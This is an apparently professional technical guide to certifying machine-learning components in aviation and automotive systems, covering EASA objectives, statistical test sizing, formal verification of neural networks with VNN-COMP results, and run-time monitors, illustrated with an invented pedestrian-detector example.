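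In a perturbation test, engineers alter the test images by a controlled amount and count how many of the network's correct answers become wrong. Suppose a network detects 2,000 pedestrians in clean images. It misses 30 of them when engineers add the noise that the camera produces at dusk, and 400 at three times that level. The 30 misses are relevant to the claim because dusk is in the operating domain. The 400 misses show how little margin there is if a camera degrades with age. EASA wants the size of the perturbation to represent the operating domain, so the maker should measure its camera's noise before choosing a setting.

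Adding noise or blur changes only pixels. The MLEAP Consortium also lists disturbances at the level of objects, scenes and whole scenarios, such as a person carrying a mattress or a crowd crossing against the lights. Testing these requires new photographs or a simulator. Some encounters, such as a child running in front of a car, are too dangerous to stage and can only be tested in simulation.

But a large number of simulated cases can give false confidence. With a million simulated encounters, the car maker could estimate the network's miss rate in the simulator to within about 0.1 percentage points, yet that rate might differ from the real one by much more. The car maker can estimate the difference by recreating recorded drives in the simulator and comparing the network's results encounter by encounter. If the network misses 3% of the pedestrians in the recordings and 1% in the recreations,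 the simulator makes pedestrians too easy to detect. EASA prefers a test set of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate. As an exception, it allows a network that imitates an existing high-fidelity model to be tested entirely on data generated by that model.

### Neuron coverage

Processing one photograph can run nearly all of a network's code, so researchers have looked for a coverage measure better suited to networks. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Stricter versions divide each neuron's output range into bands and count how many the tests reach.

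A neuron coverage score depends on the threshold for counting a neuron as active, so an applicant can raise the score by lowering the threshold, without adding a test. The score also doesn't measure whether the network's answers were right. A set of daytime photographs might activate every neuron without producing the combination of activations that makes the network miss a child at dusk.

Experiments support these doubts. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, modified existing attack methods to generate test inputs with higher neuron coverage. The resulting test sets found fewer defects, looked less natural and skewed the networks' answers towards particular classes. The MLEAP Consortium also tried neuron coverage on its aviation data, along with other tools, and considered none of them sufficient alone.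 An assessor should give little credit for a high coverage score, though engineers may still use a low one as a reason to look for missing data.

### What MLEAP found

The MLEAP Consortium worked on three aviation tasks. The first was transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, with a target of at most 10% of words wrong, whatever the speaker's accent. The second was finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy. The third was reproducing the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The researchers generally tried each method on a small, well-known dataset before applying it to aviation data.

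| What the consortium tried | What it concluded |
|---|---|
| Tools for completeness and representativeness, including principal component analysis, entropy, neuron coverage and Cleanlab | Helpful for structuring a review, but the results are imprecise and need expert analysis; no tool is enough alone |
| The same kind of analysis on numerical representations of speech | No helpful results |
| Generalisation bounds | Precise for moderately sized networks; inconclusive for deep ones |
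| Two ways of compensating for unbalanced ACAS Xu data | No clear gain in generalisation; possible gains in stability and robustness |
| Statistical tests of robustness and stability | Well suited to stability, bias and variance; they need carefully prepared data and can only sample the possible inputs |
| Formal methods | Stronger guarantees, mostly about small regions of input; many tools do not scale |
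| Field trials, benchmarks and expert review of outputs | Practical, but they give less confidence; worth considering where criticality is low |

EASA's research project identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative, but no tool it tested could isolate even a few of them. Hardly any tools exist for this purpose, so engineers have to adapt general ones. An applicant who offers a single coverage score as proof of completeness is therefore claiming more than the project could support.

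The consortium also questioned what a figure such as 95% accuracy means without an analysis of the other 5%. If the missed damage is mostly lightning strikes on one kind of panel, inspectors need to know that, and they can't tell from the overall figure.

### Predicting the gap between training and use

A network almost always does better on its training data than on new data. The difference is called the generalisation gap. Under objective LM-04 in EASA's Concept Paper, the applicant should provide a quantified limit on this gap, called a generalisation bound. The applicant should then verify the bound with the test set, under objective LM-14.

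EASA prints a classic example, the VC bound, named after the mathematicians Vapnik and Chervonenkis. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap G satisfies:

G < √((d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of training examples, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of models is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the family can reproduce every possible assignment of yes-or-no labels. A very flexible family can fit even random labels, so low training error is weak evidence that a model from that family has learned anything general. The bound is tighter when n is large relative to d.

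If d = 10,000, n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, the first term is 10,000 × ln(200), or about 53,000, and the second is about 3. Dividing their sum by a million and taking the square root gives 0.23. A network that misses 1% of pedestrians in training might then miss up to 24% in use. To reduce the gap to 0.01, the applicant would need about 1.2 billion training examples. Textbook versions of the bound usually have larger constants and would require even more examples.

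A VC dimension of 10,000 is also small for a camera network, which may have millions of weights. With d = 1,000,000 and the same million examples, the formula gives a gap of 0.83, which is almost useless to the assessor. EASA acknowledges that for large models such as neural networks, the bounds are often too large unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. It leaves open whether applicants will be able to use tighter bounds.

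Compressing the network, an approach EASA mentions, can tighten the bound by reducing the network's complexity. PAC-Bayesian theory can also give tighter bounds. It considers a random choice among networks, and the bound loosens the further training moves that choice from one fixed in advance. *VeriBound* (2026) reports a bound of this type that is only 1.5 to 2.3 times the measured error on six benchmarks. If the same ratio held for the hypothetical detector, a measured miss rate of 1% would give a limit of about 2%. There is no good reason to assume that it would. The models in that work grade steps of reasoning, and the bound also depends on how far new tasks differ from old ones and on the accuracy of the formal checker that helped to train the models, and nobody has such a checker for pedestrians.

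### Bounds from a fresh test set

In the meantime, EASA suggests instead using a bound from the testing phase. This bound does not depend on the model's complexity, but it requires a large test set in addition to the training data. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) also relies on statistics in its proposed framework for certifying AI, because formal verification becomes intractable for large modern networks.

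The usual tool is Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent test cases, the probability that the measured error differs from the true error by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting this bound to 5% with ε = 0.01 gives n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 cases. The VC bound required 1.2 billion for the same gap because it must hold for any network the training might produce, while Hoeffding's inequality only has to hold for the one network that the engineers fixed before they used the test data.

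The advantage shrinks if engineers test several versions of the network and keep the best. For 20 versions, all fixed before testing, the number of test cases required rises to about 33,400. The calculation no longer applies if the engineers change the network in response to its test results.

Hoeffding's inequality also gives a wider interval than necessary when errors are rare, because it allows for the worst case, an error rate near 50%. Suppose the invented network misses 184 of 18,400 pedestrians, or 1%. Hoeffding's inequality puts the true rate between 0% and 2%, while an exact binomial calculation puts it between about 0.9% and 1.2%, so the applicant should use the exact calculation.

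That precision matters for LM-14. Suppose the maker measured a miss rate of 0.8% in training and predicted a gap of at most 0.5 percentage points, so the rate in use should not exceed 1.3%. The test on 18,400 cases supports the prediction. A test with ten misses in 1,000 cases gives the same 1% rate, but its upper limit of about 1.8% is too high to confirm the prediction.

### Tests without a single miss

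The calculation that gave a limit of about 0.1% for 3,000 images without a miss also gives the shortest test of the invented maker's 2% claim. For 95% confidence, the test needs 149 independent encounters without a miss, since 0.98 to the power 149 is 0.049. A plan that allows one miss needs at least 236 encounters. The maker has to choose its plan in advance, because extending the test each time the network misses someone would make passing too easy.

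A good network is likely to fail the shortest test, which requires 149 encounters without a miss. A network with a true miss rate of 1%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing. If the maker instead plans 1,000 encounters and allows up to 12 misses, the confidence is still at least 95%, and the same network passes about 79% of the time.

Claims about very rare failures need far larger tests. Showing a miss rate of at most 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases without a miss. The table applies the same rule to the per-flight-hour limits that aviation authorities normally use for large aeroplanes.

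| Worst effect of the failure | Assurance level | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | About 30 million |
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

A single aircraft would take about 340,000 years to fly three billion hours. Testing before approval therefore cannot show that a network alone meets the limit for level A, or realistically for level B. But the limits apply to the whole function, so the network's own limit can be looser if other parts catch most of its errors, as the radar does in the invented car.

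### Testing every input

The calculation is different if the applicant can test every possible input. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one that tells pilots to turn and one that tells them to climb or descend. Both have lookup tables that give the correct advice at every point on a grid of positions, speeds and times. The researchers trained small networks to imitate the tables, then compared each network's advice with its table at every grid point. The networks were right at 99.65% of the points for turning and 97.77% for climbing or descending. Wherever a network was wrong, the researchers stored the correct answer in a smaller table, which the system checks before using the network.

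The combined system therefore makes no errors on the grid, so nobody has to estimate a gap. It needs 4.76 MiB of memory for turning and 222.83 MiB for climbing, while a full set of tables would need at least 4 GiB. But real aircraft fly between grid points, so the system rounds each situation to the nearest one, and the guarantee does not cover the rounding error. Christensen and colleagues warn that a production version would be much larger, with about 1.2 billion states in each part of the drone system.

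Proposed Issue 3 of EASA's Concept Paper would split LM-04 into two objectives, one for bounds calculated before testing (S-LM-06) and one for those established afterwards (SU-LM-14). Christensen and colleagues argue that an exhaustive check satisfies the second, while bounds for large networks remain too loose for the first. The maker of a pedestrian detector would have the same difficulty with the first objective. It could not meet the second with an exhaustive check, because no one can test every possible image, so it would have to rely on a fresh test set.

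### When the sample misleads

All the sample sizes above assume independent cases. Suppose the invented maker collects its 18,400 frames by taking 100 from each of 184 encounters. If the network either detects a person in all 100 frames of an encounter or misses them in all 100, the test contains only 184 independent results, and Hoeffding's margin is 10 percentage points instead of one. Counting encounters instead of frames avoids this problem, but encounters may not be independent either if the same six actors play the pedestrians or one test driver recorded every journey.

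The figures also hold only if real use resembles the test. In the earlier example, the network missed 1% of pedestrians by day and 8% at night, or 1.7% overall when a tenth of encounters were at night. If customers have 30% of their encounters at night, the overall miss rate rises to 3.1% and the claim is false, even though the network has not changed. A larger test with the original proportions would only have given a more precise estimate of the 1.7% rate. The maker can correct the total by reweighting the results if it learns the true share of night encounters, but it cannot correct for a condition it never recorded, such as a new style of reflective clothing.

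Changes to the product raise the same problem. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends linking each safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions that keep that evidence valid, so that engineers can see which claims an update affects. If the invented maker switches to a cheaper camera, its old images no longer show what the network will receive. The maker could mount both cameras side by side on a vehicle and compare the network's results on the same pedestrians. If the network misses more of them with the new camera, the maker must test the 2% claim again with new images.

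## Proving properties of a neural network

A formal verifier analyzes a network's equations instead of running the network on test images. The applicant supplies the trained network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs must have. The verifier may return a proof that the property holds for every input in the set, or a counterexample, an input in the set for which it fails. It may also run out of time, in which case the applicant learns nothing about the property.

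### From weights to a proof

A trained network is a long formula. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and passes the results through a simple function. The most common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. With ReLU, a layer with input x, weights W and constants b outputs ReLU(Wx + b), which becomes the input to the next layer.

Without the ReLUs, the network would be a single linear formula, which is easy to analyse. Each ReLU adds a bend, because it is flat for negative inputs and sloping for positive ones. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of flat and sloping ReLUs, and most research in this field aims to avoid checking them one at a time.

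A tiny network shows how. It has one input x between −1 and 1, its output is y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the property is that y is at most 1.5. (A reader may notice that y is just the size of x without its sign, so it never exceeds 1. The verifier has to work this out.)

Bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, calculates each neuron's range from the ranges of the neurons before it. Since x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie in [0, 1], and their sum, y, lies in [0, 2]. This range is correct but too wide to show whether y can exceed 1.5. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at once, but simple intervals don't record that both neurons depend on x.

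The verifier can recover the connection by splitting the problem at x = 0. If x is in [0, 1], the second ReLU is zero and y lies in [0, 1]. If x is in [−1, 0], the first ReLU is zero and y again lies in [0, 1]. The two halves cover every x, so y never exceeds 1, which proves the property. Calculating bounds, splitting wherever they are too loose, and repeating is called branch and bound.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. On [−1, 1], ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using this line for both neurons gives

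y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x cancels, which proves the property. For the lower bound, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays on or below ReLU(z). If both neurons use the same α, the terms cancel and y is at least 0. If α is 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, the bound is only y ≥ x, which allows values down to −1. The best tools therefore search for good slopes before splitting the problem into cases.

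Exact solvers turn each ReLU into a yes-or-no choice. In mixed-integer programming, a ReLU with input z between l and u (where l is negative and u positive) and output r becomes four inequalities with a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

Setting a = 0 forces r to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces r to equal z. The solver then maximizes y. Of the four combinations in the example, one gives y = x, one gives y = −x, and the other two are possible only at x = 0, so the maximum is exactly 1.

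An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver checks the same property by searching for a counterexample, an x in [−1, 1] with y above 1.5. It rules out combinations of choices that contradict each other and reports the property as proved if none remain.

Exact solvers always reach an answer if given unlimited time. Interval bounds are fast to compute and sound, meaning that they never prove a false property, but they can fail to prove a true one. These guarantees assume that the verifier has no bugs and handles rounding correctly, which the applicant has to show separately.

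### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

Much of this field developed around ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones whose lookup tables engineers wanted to compress. Christensen and colleagues report that the raw tables need hundreds of gigabytes. Cutting the number of entries in the table for turns by a factor of about 180 still left more than 2 GB, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. It takes five numbers describing the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

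In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, the first SMT solver designed for neural networks, and used it to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. One is that if an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, "clear of conflict" must not get the best score. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities. It first treats the input and output of each ReLU as unrelated numbers, then repairs the pairs that do not match, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only if repeated repairs fail. Even so, some of the original checks took days and some never finished. Christensen and colleagues say that the computation needed grows exponentially with the size of the network.

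The same checks now take seconds. They form one of the problem sets in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, and each has a time limit of 116 seconds. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all of them in the latest edition. The tools proved the property in 139 problems and found a counterexample in the other 47, so the property is false in about a quarter of the problems.

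ACAS Xu suits verification because its inputs have a physical meaning. Engineers can define "straight ahead and approaching" as a range of angles and speeds, but they cannot define "contains a pedestrian" as a set of inputs. Still, ten properties are far from a full specification, since a network could satisfy them all and turn the aircraft the wrong way in a situation they don't cover. Christensen and colleagues point out that verifiers have proved selected properties of such networks but not that the networks fully agree with the table, and their safety nets fill this gap.

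Engineers at Collins Aerospace and Boeing used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network (Cofer, 2023, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*). The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also revealed that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended. The second finding is probably more useful to an engineer, because it identifies a fault in time to fix it.

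### Local robustness

For images, researchers mostly verify local robustness. Take an image x₀ whose correct label is c, and let f_j(x) be the score that the network gives to label j for an image x. The network is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if

f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other label j and every image x with |x_i − x₀_i| ≤ ε at every pixel i

These images form a box around x₀, in which each pixel can change independently. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, so a radius of 1/255 of the scale lets each pixel's brightness change by one step, which a person could not see.

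Some networks output quantities instead of labels, such as the distance to an obstacle. For these, Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, sets a lower limit l_i(X) and an upper limit u_i(X) on each output around an input X. The network is stable if, for every input Z in the region Ω around X,

max over i of max(f_i(Z) − u_i(X), l_i(X) − f_i(Z)) ≤ 0

In words, no output ever leaves its permitted band. Ducoffe's example uses a region of 5% around X.

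An assessor should check whether the applicant's definition of robustness refers to the correct label or to the network's own output at x₀. Under the second definition, a detector that misses a child in the original photograph and in every image near it counts as robust. Even meeting the first definition is weak evidence of quality on its own. A detector that reports a pedestrian in every image would make the car undriveable, but it would be robust on every photograph of a pedestrian.

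### What the tools can handle

VNN-COMP is the best public evidence of what verifiers can do, because the organisers run every tool themselves on machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns ten points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout scores nothing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 16 problem sets in the main track. The 2026 competition grew to eleven teams and 24 sets, with 3,373 problems.

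| Tool | Method | Networks | Solved in the 2026 main track |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Straight-line bounds with optimised slopes, then branch and bound on a graphics processor; mixed-integer programming for smaller networks | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, transformer | 3,164 (94%) |
| PyRAT | Bounds from zonotopes; splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLUs of larger ones | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, transformer | 2,679 (79%) |
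| NNV | Star sets, calculated layer by layer, first approximately and then exactly if necessary | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, graph networks, control systems | 1,991 (59%) |
| Marabou | SMT search | ReLU networks such as Boeing's | Did not enter |

Zonotopes are box-like shapes with slanted sides. They can represent how neurons vary together, such as x and −x moving in opposite directions. A star set adds linear inequalities to a shape, which lets NNV represent the exact output of a ReLU layer as a collection of pieces. NNV also has a mode for larger networks that uses conformal prediction, a statistical method. This mode gives only probabilistic results, so an assessor who receives an NNV report should ask which mode produced it.

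Vibecheck came second in 2026, solving 3,108 problems. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

Results for individual problem sets are more useful to an applicant than the totals.

| Problem set | Weights | Inputs | Time limit | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 100% | 97% | 83% |
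| Bearing life (Collins) | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | About 350 s on average | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 80% | 60% | 53% |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 89% | 55% | 45% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 62% | 35% | 0% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 s on average | 100% | 83% | 0% |

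"Solved" problems include those where the tool found a counterexample, which account for 1,182 of α,β-CROWN's 3,164 answers. Nearly a third of all the problems come from the sentence set, whose networks are tiny. Without that set, the share of problems solved falls to 91% for α,β-CROWN, 71% for PyRAT and 48% for NNV.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. α,β-CROWN could solve every problem on VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, partly because some of the problems let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many weights, but they compute more complicated functions that are harder to bound. A supplier who advertises proofs for a network as large as VGG-16 should therefore also state how large a set of inputs each proof covered.

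These percentages don't predict how an applicant's own network would fare. The set with 100 classes leaves out every image that a basic method could already prove, which makes it harder than a random sample. But teams may adjust their tools to each problem set, and an ordinary engineer may not do this as well. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that calculates bounds and never splits, indicates what a non-expert might achieve. It proved 54 of the ACAS Xu properties, against 139 for the leading tools.

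The problem set closest to the invented pedestrian detector uses a cut-down version of YOLO, a well-known object detector. The property is that at least one of the detector's boxes still finds the same object, with sufficient confidence, however the pixels change within the radius. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases, but the images measure only 52 by 52 pixels. A frame from a high-definition camera has more than 750 times as many pixels. A separate set from Collins Aerospace has 1.2 million inputs, which is nearer to a real camera, and all six of its problems ended in counterexamples.

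Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list six networks trained this way. One of them, a classifier of small photographs, labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove robustness within a radius of 2/255 for 66.0%. A version trained for a radius of 8/255 labels 57.2% correctly, and robustness can be proved for 35.5%. No car maker could accept such a loss of accuracy in a pedestrian detector. An applicant who presents a high share of images with proven robustness should also report the network's ordinary miss rate.

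### The ForMuLA study

EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal verification on a real industrial network in their study Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA), published in April 2023. The network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment from a series of sensor readings, and maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. The network was a sensible choice because its inputs are physical measurements and a bad estimate does not immediately endanger a flight.

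The engineers checked stability, robustness and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that the predicted bearing life f must not go up when the readings show more wear. If inputs x and x′ are identical except that x′ shows more wear, then f(x′) ≤ f(x). This is a better property than robustness because a violation means the prediction contradicts how bearings behave.

Collins also supplied the use case to VNN-COMP, which describes the checks in detail. The robustness problems change between 2 and 16 inputs by 5% to 40%, and the monotonicity problems shift the readings by 5% to 20%. Both start from individual points in the test data. A further group of "if-then" properties requires the estimate to stay within a stated range whenever the inputs lie within given ranges. These are closer to ordinary requirements. In 2026 seven tools solved all 62 problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. Some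 of the counterexamples may be harmless. A failure at 40% does not matter if the sensors never err by that much, but the applicant needs the sensor specifications to show that they don't.

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can assess a model's stability, robustness and intended behaviour for a set of key certification objectives. The engineers also used statistical methods to check the quality of the data. EASA found that the tools needed further development to handle larger networks and more inputs. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) cite the study as a concrete example of formal methods as a means of compliance. However, the precedent is for a maintenance function with a few hundred inputs, and applying the same methods to a camera-based system would be a large step.

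### What EASA's objectives ask for

Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, includes two objectives directly relevant to this evidence. LM-12 covers stability across the whole operating domain, and LM-13 covers robustness in adverse conditions. Under LM-13, EASA calls formal methods promising but says they "appear to be limited to local evaluations".

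For networks with few inputs, that description is becoming out of date. In a session hosted by MathWorks, Collins Aerospace presents a method that covers an entire input space. It divides the space into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each one. Where a proof fails, it divides the region further. If it succeeds everywhere, the applicant has a limit on the error that doesn't depend on a confidence level, which is stronger than the statistical bounds that EASA requests under LM-04.

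Verification time depends on the number of inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into 20 slices gives 3.2 million regions. At two seconds per region, one machine would need about 74 days, and several machines could finish in a week or two. With six million inputs, just cutting each in half would create more regions than any computer could count. Cofer advises industry to start with networks that take a small number of sensor values with known limits, rather than networks that take images. He argues that such networks could be acceptable even at level A.

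For a camera, the applicant can combine proofs with sampling to support LM-12. Suppose the invented maker draws 1,000 independent images from the operating domain, measures the real noise of its camera and attempts a robustness proof for each image at that level of noise. The verifier succeeds for 980. If the maker counts the other 20 as failures, whether the verifier found a counterexample or ran out of time, it can state with 95% confidence that the network is robust to this noise on at least 97% of images in the domain. The 97% is a statistical estimate that depends on the sample, even though each of the 980 results is a proof. Under LM-16, EASA also asks the applicant to confirm that the stability checks covered the whole domain, so the maker should report the results for night, rain and other conditions separately.

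Under LM-13, EASA also suggests using exact solvers to search for inputs that fool the network. Engineers can add these inputs to the training data and retrain the network. Retraining changes the weights, so the earlier proofs no longer apply and the engineers must run the verifier again.

EASA is firmer about formal methods in the less prominent IMP-06, which requires evidence that converting the trained network for its embedded chip has not degraded its properties. EASA expects specific methods, such as formal ones, to be necessary for this. The 2026 competition introduced a new format for properties, VNN-LIB 2.0, which can describe two networks at once. An engineer could use it to state that the outputs of the trained and converted versions never differ by more than a given amount. IMP-09 and IMP-10 then require the stability and robustness checks to be repeated on the installed network.

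### The ISO documents

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, gives a methodology for choosing, applying and managing formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. It is the document to cite when an assessor asks whether a verification plan follows recognised practice.

ISO/IEC 42119-3 is broader, covering formal methods, simulation and evaluation of AI systems. The final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes these as complements to testing. Engineers can use formal methods early and throughout development, whereas simulation needs a prototype. The draft offers guidance and does not prescribe a single approach for all systems. It went to a vote in July 2025, but ISO sent it back to the committee in October and still listed it as unpublished in April 2026. Until it is published, an applicant can borrow its structure but gains little by claiming to comply with it.

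### Why local proofs do not add up to fog

Suppose a manufacturer proves that its network is locally robust around 10,000 photographs taken in clear weather, with a radius of one brightness step. The proof covers a foggy image only if every pixel is within one step of the matching pixel in one of those photographs. Even light fog changes most pixels by much more than that, so the proof won't cover any foggy images.

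Larger boxes do not solve the problem. Take a pedestrian in dark clothes, with a brightness of 60, in front of a road with a brightness of 120. A simple model of fog mixes every pixel with a uniform grey:

new brightness = t × old brightness + (1 − t) × A

Here A is the brightness of the fog, and t falls from 1 in clear air towards 0 in thick fog. With A = 200 and t = 0.5, the pedestrian becomes 130 and the road 160. A person could still see the difference. To include this image, the box must let pixels change by 70. But a box that large also includes an image in which the pedestrian and the road both have brightness 90, so the pedestrian has vanished. The verifier would find a counterexample there, but it would not show how the network copes with fog.

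A better way is to verify the network on the images that the fog formula produces. Engineers place the formula in front of the network as an extra layer and make t the only input. The set to check is then a line of images, from clear air to t = 0.5, instead of a box with six million dimensions. Branch and bound can cut that line into short pieces. Researchers call a change like fog a semantic perturbation because it corresponds to something that happens in the scene.

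The proof then covers only the formula applied to one photograph. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so t should vary across the image, and fog also scatters light from headlights. Snow is harder to model, since flakes can cover a child's face or lie on the lens, and no short formula describes all the ways they might fall. To claim anything about real fog, the maker would have to measure how closely the formula's images match photographs taken in fog.

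VNN-COMP contains several sets of this kind. In one, the camera moves instead of the pixels changing independently. In the examples that Ladner and colleagues give, the camera shifts by up to 0.01 millimetres or turns by 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 cases and found counterexamples to six. However, covering one centimetre of movement would require 500 such proofs to succeed for each image.

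Where no formula exists, researchers use a second network to generate the images. One generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance ahead of the car. Connecting it to a network that estimates distance from the image gives a single network with five inputs. A verifier can then check whether the estimate matches the requested distance for every image in a range. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of 21 such problems, though 12 of the answers were counterexamples rather than proofs. As with a simulator, a proof covers only what the generator can draw, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian behind a snowbank if the generator never draws one.

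### Proofs about the whole loop

Closed-loop verification analyses a network together with the vehicle it controls, because the effect of a wrong output depends on what the vehicle does next. The verifier starts from a set of states, such as all distances from 30 to 40 metres and all speeds up to 50 km/h. It calculates the range of commands the network could give, uses the equations of motion to find the states that could follow, and repeats. If none of these sets contains a collision, the vehicle is safe from every starting state throughout the period the calculation covers.

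Small overestimates compound. If each step makes the set of states 5% wider than it should be, the set is more than eleven times too wide after 50 steps, and it may include collisions that could never happen.

A Lyapunov function is a quantity, rather like energy, that falls at every step until the system settles. Using one avoids the build-up, because the verifier only has to show that the quantity falls in a single step from each state. In one VNN-COMP set based on a small drone, α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems, 68 of them with proofs, while PyRAT and NNV found a few counterexamples but no proofs. The set replaces the drone's physics with a small network trained to imitate it, so a proof's relevance to a real drone depends on how accurate that imitation is.

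Researchers have also proved closed-loop avoidance properties for simplified open-source versions of the ACAS X collision-avoidance networks. But a comparison of methods for such systems, cited by Christensen and colleagues, found no tool that could both settle every case and handle large problems.

To verify a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, researchers attached a generator that draws the view from the aircraft's position and heading. The combined network has four inputs. The property to prove was that the steering command stays close to a simple linear formula, and the verifiers α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV each solved all 60 problems about the network. Engineers can then use the formula, with a margin, in place of the network when they analyse the aircraft's path.

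The invented car maker could more simply leave the camera network out of the proof. It would assume that the network reports a pedestrian in time, with an error of at most one metre in the distance, and verify the rest of the system. At 50 km/h, the car travels 4.2 metres in the 0.3 seconds before the brakes respond, and another 12.1 metres while braking at 8 metres per second squared. Adding the one-metre error and a one-metre gap in front of the pedestrian gives about 18 metres. The maker can prove that the car stops in time whenever the network detects the pedestrian at that distance or further away. It still has to support its claim about the network's miss rate with tests. If the network misses someone, the assumption is false and the proof does not guarantee that the car will stop in time.

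## Run-time monitors and independent back-ups

When neither tests nor proofs can show that a network fails rarely enough, the applicant can limit the harm from the network's failures. It can add a run-time monitor, which watches the network in use and triggers a safe response when something looks wrong, or a back-up that does the network's job by other means, like the radar in the invented car. Either way, the applicant has to show that the addition works in the cases where the network fails, which is harder than showing that it works on average.

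### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Networks are usually less reliable on inputs unlike their training data, and they can be wrong with high confidence. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- The operating-domain monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach path.
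- The out-of-distribution monitor calculates each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is more extreme than in almost all the training images.
- The model-scope monitor looks inside the network. During training, it records the internal values behind correct detections, groups them and draws a box around each group. In use, it rejects an image whose values fall outside every box.

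Researchers often score such detectors by how well they separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. This is a poor guide to safety, because a network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and get a familiar one wrong. Dario and colleagues instead count how many of the network's errors each monitor rejects, how many errors it lets through, and how many correct results it rejects. The table gives these counts as shares of all 2,212 test images, with the last column derived from the others.

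| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out of distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors halve the share of images with an uncaught error, but they also reject 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have cut that share to about 12%, so an image that passes all three monitors is only slightly more trustworthy than an unchecked one. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the idea, so better ones may exist, but an assessor should still ask any supplier for the figures in the last two columns.

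The measured detection rate also depends on the choice of test images. When the researchers added random noise, the out-of-distribution monitor caught every error at all three strengths they tried, though it also rejected nearly every good image. An applicant who had tested only with noise would have reported perfect detection. With a medium "frosted glass" blur, however, the network got 38.6% of images wrong and the monitor caught fewer than one in six of those errors, presumably because such a blur barely changes the four properties it measures.

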